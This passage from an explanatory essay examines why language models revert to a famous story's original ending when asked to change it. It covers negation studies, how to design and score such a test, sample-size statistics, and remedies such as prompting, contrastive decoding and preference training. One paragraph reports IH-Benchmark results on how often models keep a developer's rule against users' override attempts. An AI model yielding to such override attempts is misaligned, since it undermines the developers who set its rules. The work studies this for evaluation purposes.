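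Candussio and colleagues then had eight people guess the words from the models' descriptions. The participants guessed correctly 38% of the time with blocking, 31% with changed representations and 23% with prompting. The study is small, but the result makes sense because a model that can't write a word may paraphrase it. Paraphrasing is useful in Taboo, where the aim is to convey the idea, but it would defeat a ban on an ending.

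### Should he not rob the store?

People also use negative wording when they ask for advice. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, but he could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store".

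The table shows how often the models' answers counted as endorsing the action.

| Models | "Should" | "Should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% |

The 77% figure depends on counting disagreement with "He should not rob the store" as endorsement of the robbery. The small models agreed with only 24% of the positive statements and 23% of the negative ones. They disagreed with most statements of both kinds, which suggests that "not" had little influence on their answers and that prohibiting an action did not make them favor it.

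Human coders who read 198 of the responses found that 39 of the 102 apparent endorsements weren't genuine. By their coding, the models overall endorsed the action 34% of the time under "should" and 26% under "should not", so the negative wording didn't increase genuine endorsement. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a companion audit of 23 models, reports that some models endorsed actions 80% to 97% of the time under negative wording, but it relies on the same agree-or-disagree scoring.

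Some commercial models were still unstable. In the robbery case, adding "not" raised the US models' apparent endorsement from 40% to 98%. Across four wordings of each dilemma, two of them more complicated, Claude Haiku 4.5's answers varied by an average of 71 percentage points, while those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash varied by 18. Grok 4.1's answers varied by 47 points without reasoning and 20 with it.

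The results show that a person's wording can affect the advice a model gives them. They don't show that the models would disobey a prohibition, because the models were judging what somebody else should do. A model's explanation may not reveal the wording's influence, since 13% of the human-coded responses gave reasons that contradicted the model's own decision.

### From forbidden words to forbidden endings

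None of these experiments forbade an outcome in a story, so applying their results to endings is an inference. The main difference is that software can block a word, but a story can express an outcome in many ways. With "die", "dead" and "death" blocked, a generator could still write that Montague buries his son. The block would also damage a version in which the lovers survive, because the text could no longer say that Romeo believes Juliet is dead.

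A ban in the prompt can apply to meaning rather than to specific words. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiment, Llama avoided naming the white bear even when the prompt banned only "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". But a story gives a model many more opportunities to break such a ban than a short description does, and a single sentence in which Romeo dies would break a ban on his death.

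A ban is probably more likely to fail on a famous ending, and more likely to backfire on an ending the model wouldn't have written anyway. With *Romeo and Juliet*, the model is already likely to write the deaths, so mentioning them adds little to their probability, but the ban may not reduce it enough to prevent them. With an unknown story, a model might never have drowned the captain if the user hadn't told it not to.

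## How should a changed-ending test be built and scored?

The experiments on riddles, documents and forbidden words each cover part of what a changed-ending test would measure. To run the whole test on stories, a tester could take these steps:

1. Choose famous works and pair each with an obscure work of the same kind.
2. Check that the model knows how the famous works end and doesn't know the obscure ones.
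3. Have the model end every story without asking for a change.
4. Ask for a changed ending in four ways: state the new outcome, negate the old one, forbid the old one, or change an earlier event.
5. Ask for several lengths and collect several outputs for every prompt.
6. Grade the outcome, the coherence of the story and any over-editing separately.
7. Compare how often the model reverts on famous works and on obscure ones.

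If the pairs are well matched, the difference in the last step is the effect of fame.

### Pairing famous works with obscure ones

A model can write the original ending of a story it has never seen because the plot leads there, because such stories usually end that way, or because the request reveals the ending, as "they do not die" does. The reversion rate on obscure works measures these influences without memory. The same influences act on famous works, where memory adds to them, so subtracting the obscure rate from the famous one should leave the contribution of memory.

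This only works if the prompts give the model the same kind of information about both stories. The tester could supply a synopsis of each that stops before the ending, so that the model can't copy the original ending from the prompt.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also needed unfamiliar stories for *ANIMASK*, a study of how language models play fictional characters. They used 20 short stories published in magazines in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts. They cut each one off 50% to 70% of the way through and kept the rest for comparison.

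Even careful pairing doesn't fully isolate the effect of exposure, because texts a model has seen also differ in other ways from texts it hasn't, as *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out. For example, some tragedies may be famous partly because their endings feel inevitable, so a model might revert to the original ending more often because of the plot, even without remembering it. The paper instead compares how predictable the same sentence is to families of models that saw it different numbers of times in training. Testers can't do this with commercial models whose training data are secret.

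A more practical check is to disguise the famous work, as Jiang and Ferraro did by renaming characters. If a model reverts to the original ending less often when Romeo and Juliet have unfamiliar names, the plot can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both versions. However, the model may still recognise the story from its feud, friar and sleeping potion, so the tester should also ask it to identify the disguised story.

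### Finding out what the model knows

Zhang and colleagues used five probes to check whether their models had memorised a story.

| Probe | What the model receives | What it has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The first 300 words | The name of the work |
| Name cloze | A 50-word passage with one character's name hidden | The name |
| Continuation | 60 words of the text | The exact words that come next |
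| Ending | The title and a synopsis of the setup | The ending |
| Title | The title, author and place of publication | Whether it knows the story |

One group of researchers kept a story only if no probe showed that any of their six models knew the text. A changed-ending test needs obscure works that meet the same standard and famous works that the probes show the models know.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes that having a model continue a passage freely reveals more of what it has memorised than having it fill in a missing name, but the continuation is harder to mark. A program can check the name exactly, whereas near matches in a continuation require judgement. The ending probe matters most for this test because it measures knowledge of the plot rather than the wording.

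Probes also produce false alarms. Zhang and colleagues reviewed every suspicious result by hand and found that none showed that a model had memorized the text. The false alarms came from names that were easy to guess, scene headings that the scripts repeated, and a few technical faults that disappeared on a second run. The researchers replaced one story because any model could guess its hidden names.

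They also kept scripts whose endings a model had predicted from the conventions of the genre. A changed-ending tester can keep such stories too, but should record the prediction. If a model predicts that the couple will marry in a romance it was not trained on, its prior favours the wedding. The endings it writes in step 3, where no change is requested, show how strong that prior is.

### Writing requests that have one meaning

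The versions of the prompt should differ only in the request, so that any difference in the results comes from the form of the request. Stating, negating and forbidding an ending can all target the same outcome. A request that changes an earlier event doesn't name an outcome, so a tester should choose changes that rule out the original ending, such as the friar's letter reaching Romeo in time.

Before any model sees a request, two people should independently write down which endings it allows. "They do not die in the tomb" allows the lovers to drown on the way to Mantua. "They live" probably allows an epilogue in which they die of old age, but a strict reader might object. If the two disagree, the tester should reword the request. Otherwise a model could fail for choosing a reasonable interpretation. This may have happened in Oram's trial, where ChatGPT kept the flood but let the siblings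 survive it.

The tester also needs several outputs for each prompt, because a model usually generates text partly at random. If it reverts to the original ending 18% of the time, a single output will probably not show the problem, while five outputs have a 63% chance of including at least one reversion (1 − 0.82⁵ ≈ 0.63).

### Grading the outcome on its own

A grader should put each output into one of five groups:

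- *Changed*: the story ends as the user asked.
- *Original*: the story reverts.
- *Undone*: the story makes the change and later contradicts it, which is drift.
- *Neither*: the story has some other ending or leaves the matter open.
- *No ending to grade*: the model declined, or something cut the text short.

Without the "neither" group, graders would have to mislabel stories that leave the decision open. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, models played the characters from the point where each story was cut off. Only 7 of the 240 resulting stories ended with a goal achieved, whereas 39 of the 40 originals resolved their central conflict. In one original script, a secretary accepts a deal that would save her cousin, but in all six models' versions she neither accepts nor refuses it. Nobody had told the models to write an ending, so a direct request should produce fewer stories that avoid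 a decision.

The tester should ask a narrow question about the outcome, such as "Is Juliet alive at the end? Quote the sentence that shows it." An LLM judge can answer this without seeing the user's request. The tester can also rename the characters before grading, so that the judge's memory of Shakespeare is less likely to affect its answer.

To measure over-editing, the tester can list facts that the change shouldn't affect, such as the feud and the secret marriage, and count how many the output contradicts. Omitted facts don't count as contradictions. The tester can grade coherence separately, based on whether the story explains how the lovers survive. If a grader combined these measures into one score, a well-written story that reverted to the original ending could score the same as a clumsy one that followed the instruction.

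LLM judges agree only moderately with people about stories, so people should grade a sample too. The judge's errors can hide part of the effect of fame. Suppose a judge catches 90% of reversions but also mistakes 5% of other endings for reversions. If the true reversion rates are 18% for famous works and 6% for obscure ones, the judge will report about 20% and 10%, shrinking the gap from 12 points to about 10.

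*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) checks its whole procedure by comparing two sets of outputs from the same model. There is no real difference between the sets, so an analysis that regularly reports one is faulty. A tester can also mix Shakespeare's last scene in with the outputs to check that the grader marks it as the original ending.

### Scoring by similarity

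Girard and Piccardi propose an automatic alternative to grading, which they call the delta score. It compares the output with a changed ending written by a person and with the original ending:

delta = similarity to the changed ending − similarity to the original ending

A positive score means that the output is closer to the changed ending. Any measure of similarity will do, including ROUGE-L.

Because a model can get a delta near zero by matching neither text, they also report an adjusted score, which adds delta to the similarity to the changed ending. For GPT-4o on TimeTravel, with no example in the prompt, they report a similarity to the changed ending of 46.9 and an adjusted score of 38.9. Delta is therefore 38.9 − 46.9 = −8.0, and the similarity to the original ending must be 54.9. The table applies the same calculation to some of their other results.

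| Model | Similarity to changed ending | Similarity to original | Delta | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on the task | 61.5 | 76.9 | −15.4 | 46.1 |
| GPT-4o, no example | 46.9 | 54.9 | −8.0 | 38.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no example | 22.2 | 23.0 | −0.8 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o, one fixed example | 28.4 | 28.9 | −0.5 | 27.9 |

Ranking the models by delta alone puts them almost in reverse order. The trained model's endings were closest to the human rewrites, but it had the worst delta because those rewrites reuse most of the original. Gemini had a good delta because its endings resembled neither the original nor the human rewrites. The adjusted score corrects this ranking, but a wrong ending can still score well.

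In the football story about Julie, for example, GPT-4o's wrong ending, the tie, scored 66.7 on ROUGE-L, the highest of the four endings that Girard and Piccardi print. It scored higher than GPT-4o's better ending, in which Julie cheers her team's win from the stands, and a similar ending by the trained model, which scored 62.7.

Subtracting the similarity to the original doesn't solve the problem here, because it still ranks GPT-4o's better ending below the tie: by a hand count of shared words, their deltas are about −10 and −7. By the same count, an exact copy of the original would score about 81 for similarity to the rewrite, higher than any of the four endings. Its delta would be about −19, so delta does at least penalize plain copying.

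GPT-4o's fourth ending, written after a fixed example, received only 16.7. It began a longer scene, and the limit of about 50 tokens cut it off before anyone in the scene scored. Under a similarity metric, this counts as a very bad ending, although the story never reached its ending.

The score is also weak for a play because two good versions in which the lovers survive may share hardly any sentences. An excellent output can therefore look nothing like the tester's reference, and delta would then be close to zero, as it was for Gemini. High similarity to the original is still a useful sign that a model may be reproducing Shakespeare's last act, but a grader has to determine whether Juliet survives in the new version.

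### Results that are easy to misread

A model can pass the test by remembering a different version of the story. The Library of Congress holds at least seven printings of *Romeo and Juliet* with the deathbed conversation that Garrick added. Asking for Juliet to wake while Romeo is alive is a poor test because a model could satisfy the request by remembering Garrick's version, though that version wouldn't help it save both lovers.

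*King Lear* is riskier still. In 1681 Nahum Tate gave it a happy ending, in which Lear regains his throne and Cordelia marries Edgar, and theatres performed his version, in whole or in part, until 1838. If a model asked for a happy *Lear* marries Cordelia to Edgar, it may be reproducing Tate's ending. A tester can reduce this risk by asking for an outcome that no known adaptation uses, or by testing several changed outcomes for each work and comparing the results for those with and without a precedent.

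Refusals are another source of error, partly because some don't look like refusals. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three kinds: a safety filter can stop the output, the system can reject input that fails a validation check, including one for copyright, or the model can decline in ordinary text. When a filter stops the output, the software still reports a successful response, with a code marking it as a refusal. Developers can also have refused requests sent to another Claude model, but a tester should turn this off because it would mix two models' results in one test.

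Other companies also filter known text. Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* lists a separate code for output stopped for a possible copyright violation, so a tester can tell it apart from a story that ended naturally or reached the length limit. Microsoft has a filter for "protected material", such as song lyrics and articles.

Outputs stopped by a copyright filter aren't reversions, but dropping them can bias the result. The filter is most likely to stop a story when the model starts to recite the original, so many of the stopped outputs may have been about to revert. Suppose that out of 100 outputs, 80 follow the change, 10 revert and the filter stops 10. Leaving out the stopped ones gives a reversion rate of 11%, but the true rate could be from 10% to 20%. The tester should report that range. Using out-of-copyright works may reduce the problem.

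### How many stories are enough?

Suppose that a model reverts on 18% of famous works and 6% of obscure ones. These are invented figures, and they give an effect of fame of 12 percentage points. If the tester takes one output per story, the usual 95% margin of error for the difference between two independent groups is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

p₁ and p₂ are the two reversion rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stories. The last column of the table shows how often a test of that size would find a statistically significant difference if the true rates were 18% and 6%.

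| Stories in each group | Margin | Range for the effect of fame | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 points | −0.5 to 24.5 | 47% |
| 100 | 8.9 points | 3.1 to 20.9 | 76% |
| 200 | 6.3 points | 5.7 to 18.3 | 96% |

With 50 stories in each group, the test would miss a threefold difference about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 111 stories per group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends doing this kind of calculation before deciding how many questions to write.

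The formula also gives margins that are too narrow for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that, with 100 questions, a standard 95% interval for a single score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worst when a model makes no mistakes. If it never reverts in 50 stories, the standard method gives a margin of zero, as if the tester had proved that it never would. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which would allow for a true reversion rate of up to 7% here.

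Collecting more outputs from each story doesn't fully make up for having few stories, because the outputs aren't independent. A model that reverts to the original ending of *Romeo and Juliet* once is likely to do so again. Four forms of request, three lengths and five repetitions give 60 outputs per story, or 3,000 from 50 stories. Treating these as 3,000 independent results would give a margin of error of 1.6 points, which is too small.

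Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on school mathematics problems built from templates, with many variants of each. A small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation across selections of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals stayed about the same width but contained the right score only 51% of the time.

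The standard correction divides the number of outputs by a *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of outputs per story, and ρ measures how similar the results for the same story are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect for 60 outputs would be 30.5, so 3,000 outputs would be equivalent to about 98 independent ones, and the margin would be 8.9 points instead of 1.6. Collecting more outputs from those 50 stories would never raise the equivalent number above 100. In Qiu's mathematics problems ρ was about 0.74, and at that value extra outputs would add even less information.

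The tester can estimate ρ from a small pilot. Qiu used 15 questions to predict that moving from 100 templates to 10 would multiply the spread by 3.49, and the measured factor on other questions was 3.52. The pilot shouldn't share stories with the main test.

Comparing forms of request takes fewer stories, because the tester can try both "they live" and "they do not die" on the same work. But the four forms allow six comparisons, and if those were independent, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one looked significant by luck. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across all the comparisons, including any the tester might have preferred to leave out.

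### Measuring drift in longer stories

The rate of drift depends on the story's length. In another invented example, each paragraph has a 2% chance of contradicting the change, whatever happened in the earlier ones. The chance that a story of n paragraphs drifts at least once is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Paragraphs | Stories that drift |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 30 | 45% |

The same model could therefore look reliable in a one-paragraph test and unreliable in a 30-paragraph one. The share of stories that drift isn't a fair way to compare two models that write stories of different lengths.

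The risk that a story contradicts the change is unlikely to be the same in every paragraph. It should be higher in a familiar scene, such as the one in the tomb, than in a newly invented journey to Mantua. To find out, the grader can record the paragraph in which each story first contradicts the change. The risk for a given paragraph is the number of stories that first contradict the change there, divided by the number that had not contradicted it earlier.

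Grading every paragraph separately also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of paragraphs, it will flag 26% of 30-paragraph stories that contain no drift. A person should read every passage the judge flags. This mistake is easy to make with *Romeo and Juliet*, because even in a version where Juliet survives, her family may find her drugged and mourn her as dead.

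## What makes a model keep to the changed ending?

A user who wants Romeo and Juliet to survive can change only the prompt. Someone running an open model can also change how the software chooses each word, and a developer can retrain the model. Researchers have tested all three kinds of remedy on word counts, proverbs, chat replies and short questions. None of these experiments involved a changed ending, so we can only infer how well the remedies would work on a play.

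### Say what should happen

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the company's current Claude models, recommends telling a model what to do instead of what not to do. For formatting, it suggests asking for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" instead of writing "Do not use markdown". By the same logic, "Romeo and Juliet live" should work better than "do not let them die". The guide gives no data to support its advice.

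In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on a task that a program can check. They asked eleven models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words and phrased the requirement in several equivalent ways. The table shows how often the models complied.

| Wording | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
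| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |

The plain "do not" version did worse than the positive one, but the double negative in the last row did just as well, so negative wording alone can't explain the differences. In a separate comparison of nine models, compliance fell from 54.9% to 36.7% when the researchers kept the sentence positive but moved the number to the end. Across all twelve wordings in the study, those containing "exactly N words" scored above 46%, and the others scored 41% or less. It may therefore help to state plainly that the characters survive, as well as forbidding their deaths.

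The wording of the instruction may matter less for a story than for a word count, since a writer can keep Juliet alive in many ways. When Zhan and colleagues accepted any answer of 8 to 12 words, phrasing the instruction with "do not" no longer made a clear difference.

*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) examines the standing rules that programmers write for coding agents, which are models that work on software largely on their own. In two combinations of model and software, the agents followed prohibitions significantly less often than direct instructions. Conditional rules also did badly, with Claude Opus 5 following 64% of them compared with 78% of direct instructions. Adding a reason, which Anthropic recommends, made no significant difference for that model. So a model will probably follow "Juliet wakes before Romeo arrives" more reliably than "if Romeo reaches the tomb, have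 Juliet wake first".

Stricter wording helps only up to a point. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models keep to a developer's rule when a user asks them to break it. Average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the rule explicitly rejected attempts to override it, but was only 85.0% with an even stricter version. With the strictest wording, DeepSeek V3.1's compliance fell from 88.6% to 41.1%.

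### Name the events and ask for an outline

A user can also say how the lovers survive, for example that the friar's letter arrives and Romeo waits in the tomb until Juliet wakes. This answers the hardest question for the model, and each named event makes their survival more natural in the text that follows. There is little evidence for this. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* suggests that spelling out the steps of the wanted alternative may help with code, but it does not test the idea. The user also does part of the inventing by naming the events, so this method doesn't suit a test of whether the model can work out consequences itself.

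Asking for an outline first makes the model commit to an ending before it writes any scenes. The system in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) starts with a premise of about 300 words that covers the story from beginning to end. For longer works, it expands this into a synopsis that includes the resolution, then into acts, and finally into a plan for each chapter. A user can read the premise in a minute or two and correct a tragic ending before the model writes thousands of words leading to it.

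Outlines are common in story-writing systems, but a good outline doesn't guarantee a good text. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (2026) compares seven systems and finds only a moderate correlation between their rankings for outlines and for finished texts. A model can also stray from its own plan, and a changed ending depends on the last part of that plan. Zierstek and colleagues, whose model plans each book before writing it, say that consistency over long texts remains a challenge and leave better plan-following to future work.

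A mistake in the outline can also spread. *Planning Beyond Text* (2026) warns that early inconsistencies carry over into later steps, and that a rigid outline makes complex revisions harder. If Romeo is supposed to live but the outline still keeps the friar's letter from reaching him, the later scenes may all lead to his death.

### An early instruction against a growing pattern

Even a clear request may lose influence as the text grows. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, measured how long a model keeps following an instruction when the conversation repeatedly contradicts it. In the simplest version, the user tells the model to answer every question with "USA". The experimenters then add 1 to 50 questions, each with a prewritten "EU" reply presented as the model's own, and ask one more question. In other versions, the instruction calls for an answer that changes with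 each question, such as a Russian translation of it, while the prewritten replies are in French.

They tested 13 models at twelve conversation lengths. The table shows how often some of them followed the instruction, averaged over all the lengths.

| Model | Fixed phrase | Varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% |
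| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Average of all 13 | 27% | 43% |

With a fixed phrase, only six of the thirteen models still followed the instruction more than half the time after three contrary replies. General ability did not predict which models would keep following it, at least for fixed phrases.

A long, familiar story could act in the same way. The request to save the lovers comes once, at the start, and then the balcony scene, the secret wedding and Mercutio's death follow as in Shakespeare. Each scene is further evidence that the text is the original play, in which the lovers die.

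The comparison is imperfect, and most of the differences should make the instruction easier to follow in a story. Every "EU" reply breaks the instruction, whereas the balcony scene is compatible with a happy ending. Stories also consist of varied sentences. In a follow-up with three models, Camassa and Shiller found that the average rate of following the instruction was 39% when the model repeated a fixed phrase and 43% when it sorted each question into one of two categories with a single word. The rate was 57% and 69% in two versions where the model wrote a few sentences about a random topic. Varied output thus seemed to help more than engagement with the question did. Repeating one word is an extreme case, and a play should be less likely to make the model break its instruction.

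Camassa and Shiller also tried a hint, which told the model that someone had written the earlier replies in advance, that these prewritten replies would stop at some point, and that it should still follow the instruction. Five of the six models improved. Gemma 3 12B rose from 14% to 54% and GPT-5.2 from 73% to 90%, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to 52%. The average gain of 8 points was far from statistically significant. Camassa and Shiller attribute Llama's fall to noise in a small sample, but that seems doubtful, since each figure averages several conversation lengths with 15 trials at each. The equivalent hint for a story would tell the model that the early scenes will follow Shakespeare but the ending must not.

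Repeating the request is another easy remedy. Anthropic advises users to put long documents above their instructions and to include reminders in user messages during very long conversations. A user who asks for a play one act at a time can restate the changed outcome before each act. Camassa and Shiller gave their instruction only once, so their results don't show how much a reminder would help.

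The wording of a reminder could matter. When models had to predict whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern before answering the final question, GPT-5.2's rate for fixed phrases rose from 10% to 33%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 41% to 14%. The models usually predicted that they would follow the pattern, and that prediction then became part of the conversation. A reminder should probably state that the lovers live, rather than ask the model how it expects the play to end.

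### Subtracting what the model would have written anyway

Someone who can see a model's scores for each token can strengthen the instruction directly. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced a method called *context-aware decoding*. The software runs the model twice for every token, once with the instruction in the prompt and once without it, and combines the two sets of scores:

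adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the instruction − a × score without it

The number a sets the strength of the correction, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose that only two continuations are possible, one in which Juliet wakes in time and one in which she doesn't. Without the instruction, the log-odds that she wakes in time (the natural logarithm of the odds) are −4.6, or about 99 to 1 against. With the instruction they are −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 38%. If a is 0.5, the adjusted log-odds are:

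1.5 × (−0.5) − 0.5 × (−4.6) = −0.75 + 2.3 = +1.55

The instruction had shifted the log-odds by 4.1. The method adds another half of that shift, which raises the probability that she wakes in time from 38% to about 82%. Yoon and colleagues' training target for negation exaggerates the effect of "not" in the same way.

Shi and colleagues tried this on the memo trap, where the instruction asks for an unfamiliar ending to a proverb. With a = 1, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 50.6% for LLaMA 30B and from 82.0% to 88.7% for FLAN-T5 11B, which was already good at following instructions. In the OPT family, larger models gained more.

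The method can cause over-editing because it penalises anything that is more probable without the instruction, including details outside the ending that should stay. Suppose a sentence about the families' feud has log-odds of +3 without the instruction and +1 with it, perhaps because happy retellings mention the feud less often. With a = 0.5, the adjusted log-odds are 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = 0, so the sentence's probability falls from 73% to 50%. With a = 1, it falls to 27%.

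Later results are much less favourable. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with a = 1 on four open models from 2023 and 2024 that had to answer questions about a document. Average accuracy fell from 35% to 13% for Llama 3 8B and from 45% to 13% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama kept writing after giving the answer. Qwen stopped too early and shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Mistral sometimes produced rows of underscores. The scoring required an exact match, which penalises answers that run on, but scores on a more lenient measure also fell steeply.

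These models may have had little to gain from the extra push. When a document contained a false answer, ordinary decoding gave the remembered true one only about 5% of the time or less, so the push mostly overshot. With a famous ending, there might be more remembered answers to correct, but stopping early would still ruin the last act of a play.

One variant, AdaCAD, makes the correction stronger where the two sets of scores disagree more. Its accuracy with Llama 3 8B was 32%, much closer to the ordinary level. In a story, it should act mainly where the plots diverge. Jiang and colleagues propose another variant, which relies more on the model's memory when the model is less confident with the document than without it. With false documents, this variant raised the share of remembered true answers to between 16% and 33%. That is useful for facts, but with a changed ending it would make the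 model return to the original more often.

All these methods need the model's scores, so users of chatbots that return only text can't apply them. Running the model twice also doubles the computation, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes.

### Training on pairs of replies

Training takes more work at the start but adds none when the model writes. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, trained models to avoid a topic the prompt rules out (the "pink elephant") and discuss a named alternative (the "grey elephant"). For example, a chatbot for British universities must not bring up American ones.

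They built the training data in three steps:

1. A model plans and writes a conversation in which the chatbot ends up mentioning the forbidden topic.
2. The model criticises the last reply and rewrites it without that topic.
3. The two versions form a pair, and training makes the rewritten reply more probable relative to the original one.

The last step uses direct preference optimization, a standard technique. The researchers call the whole procedure *direct principle feedback*. It produced 162,000 conversations and took about 2,000 hours on high-end chips. The table shows how often models mentioned the forbidden topic in test conversations. None of these topics had appeared in training.

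| Model | No ban | With ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B, after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before training, telling OpenHermes 13B not to mention certain topics had no effect. After training, the ban worked almost as well as it did for GPT-4, a much stronger model. Without a ban, the trained model mentioned the topics as often as before, so it had learned to obey the ban rather than to avoid the topics. A developer who trains for changed endings would likewise want the model to change the ending only when told to, because it should still know how Shakespeare's play ends.

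Camassa and Shiller also found that this kind of training helps against a contrary pattern. They tested three versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from different stages of training. With varied answers, the version trained only to imitate good replies followed the instruction 4% of the time. Preference training raised this to 22%, and a further stage of reinforcement learning brought no additional gain.

It is unclear whether these gains would carry over to a long story. Castricato and colleagues tested a single reply at the end of each conversation, and the trained chatbot could succeed by changing the subject. A model writing a story can't do that, because the tomb scene needs an outcome, and the model also has to keep to the change for many pages. The obvious next step would be to train on pairs of complete stories, one that reverts to the original ending and one that keeps the change, and to measure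 drift at several lengths. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* came closest to this by rewarding whole endings, but those were only a few sentences long.

Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, tried to train older models to handle negation by adding two training tasks built from Wikipedia. In *next-sentence polarity prediction*, the model receives one sentence and predicts whether the next contains a negation. In the other task, it receives two sentences and predicts whether the second really follows the first. In half of the pairs, the researchers reversed the second sentence by adding or removing a negation. For example, after "The computer screen stayed blank", the true continuation is "It didn't display any images" and the false one is "It displayed some images".

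On CondaQA, a set of questions about passages with negation, RoBERTa-base improved from 48.2% to 56.1% with the first task and 57.3% with the second. The share of questions it answered correctly for both the original passage and all three edited versions rose from 2.4% to 17.6% with the second task. Continuing a changed ending is similar to the second task, because "her parents forgave her" can follow "Juliet lived to be eighty" more naturally than "her parents buried her" can.

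However, Rezaei and Blanco tested BERT and RoBERTa, which classify text and fill in blanks, and did not test text generation. The larger RoBERTa also gained less from the same task, about 3 points. Current models start from a far higher level, so any benefit may be even smaller.

To prepare their data, Rezaei and Blanco first asked Llama 2 and GPT-4 to add or remove a negation in a sentence and change nothing else. The models kept making further changes that preserved the sentence's original meaning. Rezaei and Blanco suspect that training for truthfulness made the models less likely to contradict facts from Wikipedia. The researchers used hand-written rules instead, which were right in 96 of 100 cases.

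### Reasoning before writing and checking afterwards

Extended reasoning gives a model a chance to notice the conflict before it writes. In Camassa and Shiller's experiment, the rate at which GPT-5.2 followed the instruction rose with reasoning from 17% to 64% for fixed phrases and from 57% to 92% for varied answers. (The main results give 10% instead of 17%.) Hermes 4 70B improved more, from 2% to 68% and from 4% to 60%.

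Reasoning can also lead a model away from the instruction. In one case, Hermes was asked to translate into Russian after 43 replies in French. It wavered, then concluded that the user had probably meant French. Similarly, the reasoning model in Jang and colleagues' experiment decided that the infertile rabbits were only "temporarily infertile". In another case, Hermes reasoned that the answer should be "USA" and then wrote "EU". So even when a model's reasoning plans the changed ending correctly, the story may not follow the plan.

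A second pass can catch such errors by comparing the finished text with the request. The system in *Long Story Generation via Knowledge Graph and Literary Theory* (2025) has a similar final step, which checks the story's ending against the first outline and the characters' main goals. For a changed ending, the check should use the user's request instead, since the outline may already contain the mistake.

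When Castricato and colleagues made their training data, they found that the model tended to leave the forbidden topic in the last reply when revising it if the plan for the original conversation was still in its context. They therefore deleted the plan before asking for a revision. A user can do something similar by opening a new conversation and pasting in only the request and the finished story.

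To illustrate what a second pass could achieve with invented numbers, suppose that 18% of stories revert, the checker catches 90% of these, and 80% of the revisions succeed. The reversion rate then falls to 18% × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20), or about 5%. If the checker also wrongly flags 5% of the good stories, about 4% of all stories are revised unnecessarily, and some may get worse. The second pass requires one more reading of every story and a rewrite of about a fifth of them.

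A revision can also change too little of the text. If the model replaces only the final scene, Juliet may leave the tomb alive even though the Chorus still announces in the prologue that the lovers will die. Rewriting the whole last act avoids some of these contradictions, but it also gives the model another chance to return to the original ending.
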